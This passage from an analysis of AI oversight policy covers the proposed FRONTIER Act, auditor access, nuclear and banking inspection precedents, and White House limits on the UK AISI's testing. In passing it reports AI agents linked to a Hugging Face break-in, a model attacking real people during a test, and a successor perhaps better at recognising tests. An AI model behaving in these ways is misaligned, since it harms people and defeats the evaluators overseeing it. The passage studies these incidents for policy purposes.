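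The last gap is that regulators can't ask useful questions about a model until they know it exists, and for a model that never leaves the company, they usually learn this only from the company. In the EU, the detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results is due when the company puts the model on the market. For an internal model, officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes. A US Senate proposal from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applied only once the model left the developer's custody.

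### The proposed FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would close several of these gaps. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual outside audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need continuous assessment by a government-licensed verification organisation. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

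The licensed verifier would be much more useful than the annual auditor, because it would judge whether the company's safeguards, including those for internal use, were good enough. It would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would have to disclose any significant limit on that access, and report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Officials could order an extra assessment after a serious incident. A company would then find it harder to limit the dates under review, as OpenAI did when it brought in METR and Redwood Research.

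If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend development or internal use of the model, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). This would largely answer Rosenbacke and colleagues' objection that an outsider at an AI company cannot stop anything.

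However, the bill's standard for "good enough" is weak. A company would need to reduce risk until a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. A verifier who expected the model to speed up medical research could accept dangers that another verifier would reject, and both could defend their conclusions under the bill.

The bill also would not have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack sooner than it did. A company would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, counted from when it had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Such a rule does little when a company has not yet recognised an incident. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, and it went public a day later, well inside the deadline.

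Companies could redact trade secrets from published reports, so most of what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment could stay hidden from the public. But officials could read a verifier's full report and supporting material, and challenge excessive redactions. The bill is unclear about whether this applies to the annual audit. The audit provisions give officials only the redacted report, while the general rule on redactions requires the company to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official.

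The bill also does not directly require anyone to measure the automation of AI research. It defines catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or property damage that a single incident could cause. A verifier might decide it needs figures on how fast research is accelerating to judge that risk, but could also reasonably decide it does not.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Lori Trahan. He took it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and the bill-tracking site LegiScan listed no further action by early September (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up that month and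 add rules on containing AI, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Still, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises AI companies to expect more congressional scrutiny after the Democrats' gains in November, with inquiries starting early in the new Congress.

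Even if the bill passed quickly, inspections would be slow to start. If it became law in January 2027, officials could take until July to write the licensing rules. Very large companies would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if a licence were issued immediately, that would put the deadline in mid-2028, when Chan and colleagues expect AI to be able to automate most months-long AI research projects. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on audits and incident reports, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If that ban took effect before the federal audits began, the country could temporarily have less outside review.

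### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Charnock and colleagues cite two US industries as precedents for the resident auditors that the September paper suggests. In both, the inspectors work for or answer to the government, and the company cannot choose them or send them away.

| | Nuclear plants | National banks | METR at Anthropic from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Federal rules give inspectors immediate access, equal to that of regular employees | Federal law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question officers under oath | Agreement with Anthropic |
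| Who chooses the inspectors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Anthropic, with METR choosing its own staff |
| Who pays | Plant operators, through fees to the NRC | Banks, through charges paid to the OCC | METR, mainly from donations |
| What the public sees | Inspection reports, without sensitive security details | Formal enforcement orders and regular financial data, but not examination reports | METR's findings, with narrow redactions |

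The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules are a good model for access. A plant operator must give the commission's inspectors free office space on site, and staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. An AI company under the same rules could not prepare for a visit. The commission also publishes routine inspection reports, so people can see small problems before they grow.

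The comparison with nuclear plants is weaker on what inspectors would do once inside. A reactor stays in one place, changes slowly and has detailed technical limits, so an inspector can compare a pressure reading with the permitted range. AI companies run their agents in several data centres, change the agents' permissions all the time, and have no agreed safe range for most of what matters. An inspector visiting the office would see very little without access to the company's computer systems. Nuclear regulators also control the licence to operate, and no US regulator has a comparable power over the training of an AI model.

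Banking is a closer comparison in this respect. Examiners read confidential records, question managers and judge whether a bank's internal controls work, much as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring. The largest banks have examiners on site year-round. Banks also hold valuable secrets, and the damage from a bank's failure can spread well beyond the bank itself.

But bank examination would be a poor model for deciding whether to publish reports on AI companies. Banks are not allowed to publish their examiners' reports, partly because news of a weakness could start a run on deposits. AI companies hold no deposits, and although a report could help hackers, the sensitive details could be redacted. Banks also publish standardised accounts that outsiders can study instead, while AI companies publish nothing comparable about their internal models.

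Inspectors can also find a danger and fail to get it fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them fast enough. A right of entry for AI evaluators would need to come with deadlines and penalties. The FRONTIER Act has some of these. A company would get 14 days to answer a verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then say whether the answer was adequate.

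### What a credible audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what an audit would have to include before outsiders could rely on it. Its contributors include Bengio, Mindermann and Sastry, who also co-wrote the September paper, and three people from METR, which works in the field that the proposal would expand.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal AI use, because a model that looks safe in a test can be dangerous under lax supervision. Auditors would see training processes, records of safety decisions and how the company divides its compute, and they would choose their own criteria rather than only check the company's claims. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they change. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusion.

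They also propose four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 roughly matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires greater access to confidential evidence and less trust in the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

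A law can require a company to hand over its records, but auditors cannot yet reliably confirm that they have received everything from a company determined to hide some of it. METR could show that its first set of OpenAI transcripts was incomplete, but only because OpenAI had also supplied the agents' messages. A dishonest company could have withheld those too, although a legal duty would make that riskier.

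### Evaluators who depend on the companies

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would choose and presumably pay its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient in order to keep the client. For the annual audit, the bill bars the company and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result, but the company could still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year.

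Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for an "auditor of auditors", like the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. The FRONTIER Act would give much of this role to the Under Secretary, who would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. That should encourage verifiers to be strict. However, the bill would also protect them from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, and the threat of lawsuits is one of the main reasons financial auditors are careful.

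It would be better for companies to pay the government and for the government to assign the verifier, as in the nuclear and banking systems. The bill already has officials collect fees from large developers to fund a public register, and Congress could extend those fees to cover assessments. No single company could then punish an evaluator for a bad report by taking its business elsewhere, though an agency funded by an industry may also worry about upsetting it.

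Compulsory access could also make companies less open. OpenAI's researchers spoke openly to METR, but staff facing an inspector with the power to fine might, on their lawyers' advice, answer only what the law requires. WilmerHale already advises companies to "think carefully" before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress and regulators. That advice is sensible for a client, but it could lead to fewer promises like Amodei's. A law should therefore set a minimum level of access and allow companies to offer more.

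### Too few experts, and too many secrets in one place

Few people can evaluate a frontier AI company, and the companies want to hire most of them. A government inspectorate would struggle to match the companies' pay. Compulsory audits might then become what Brundage and colleagues call a "checkbox exercise", in which people who do not understand the systems produce a lot of paperwork.

The EU's code and the FRONTIER Act both allow for the shortage of qualified evaluators. The code excuses a company that searched early for an evaluator and failed to find a qualified one. Under the bill, the deadline for hiring a verifier starts only when the government has licensed one that can take a client, so a lack of good applicants could delay the assessments indefinitely. The bill also lets verifiers subcontract specialist work and requires an annual official report on whether the market has enough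 verifiers. These measures are reasonable, but they won't by themselves train more evaluators. Starting with the few largest companies, as the bill does, would make the shortage easier to manage.

The risk of leaks is a stronger objection to compulsory access than to Anthropic's arrangement with METR. A verifier that worked for several companies would hold secrets from all of them, and a government office that received every unredacted report would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company instead of keeping copies. The FRONTIER Act allows only officials who need incident reports to see them, and exempts assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests.

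Companies can also use security rules as an excuse for obstruction. For the annual audit, the bill would let them ban copying and restrict note-taking. An auditor who couldn't take notes on thousands of pages of agent logs would have little useful access. Restrictions on licensed verifiers have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and Congress could easily apply the same wording to the annual audit.

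### When a government restricts access

Governments can also have their own reasons to restrict evaluators' access. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until US authorities had tested them. A US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

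Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report. Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying only a set of US organisations could use it. AISI had no legal right to object, because companies had always given it early access voluntarily.

The request had a defensible reason. A model that is very good at finding security flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a government may want to repair its own systems before more people get the model. But it was odd to exclude AISI. Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of AISI's tests that July, so AISI had unusually good reasons to examine the successor. Earlier access would also have given outsiders more time to work out whether Mythos 5.1 was safer or just better at recognising tests,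 which AISI's November results left open.

Outsiders could not easily judge whether the White House was following a consistent rule. The official called the request standing policy for every new frontier model. But according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Evaluators face the same problem when a company refuses access without explanation, but with the White House they have no higher authority to complain to.

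On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that companies could again share models with AISI before release (relayed in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Two days earlier, President Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. So within three weeks the administration had dropped its objection to foreign testing and moved towards compulsory reporting at home. Both changes were welcome, but a policy that an administration can reverse so easily is no more dependable than a company's promise.

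A statute could make such interference harder by requiring officials to give written reasons for blocking an evaluator, limiting how long the block lasts and letting a court review it. The FRONTIER Act already has similar protections for companies. An emergency order against a model would need a stated basis and would expire after 45 or 90 days unless renewed, and the company could challenge it in court. Even if an American law gave evaluators the protections they need, it would not give AISI a right of entry. Britain would need an agreement with the US or its own law making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That British law would not cover models that a company used only internally in the US.
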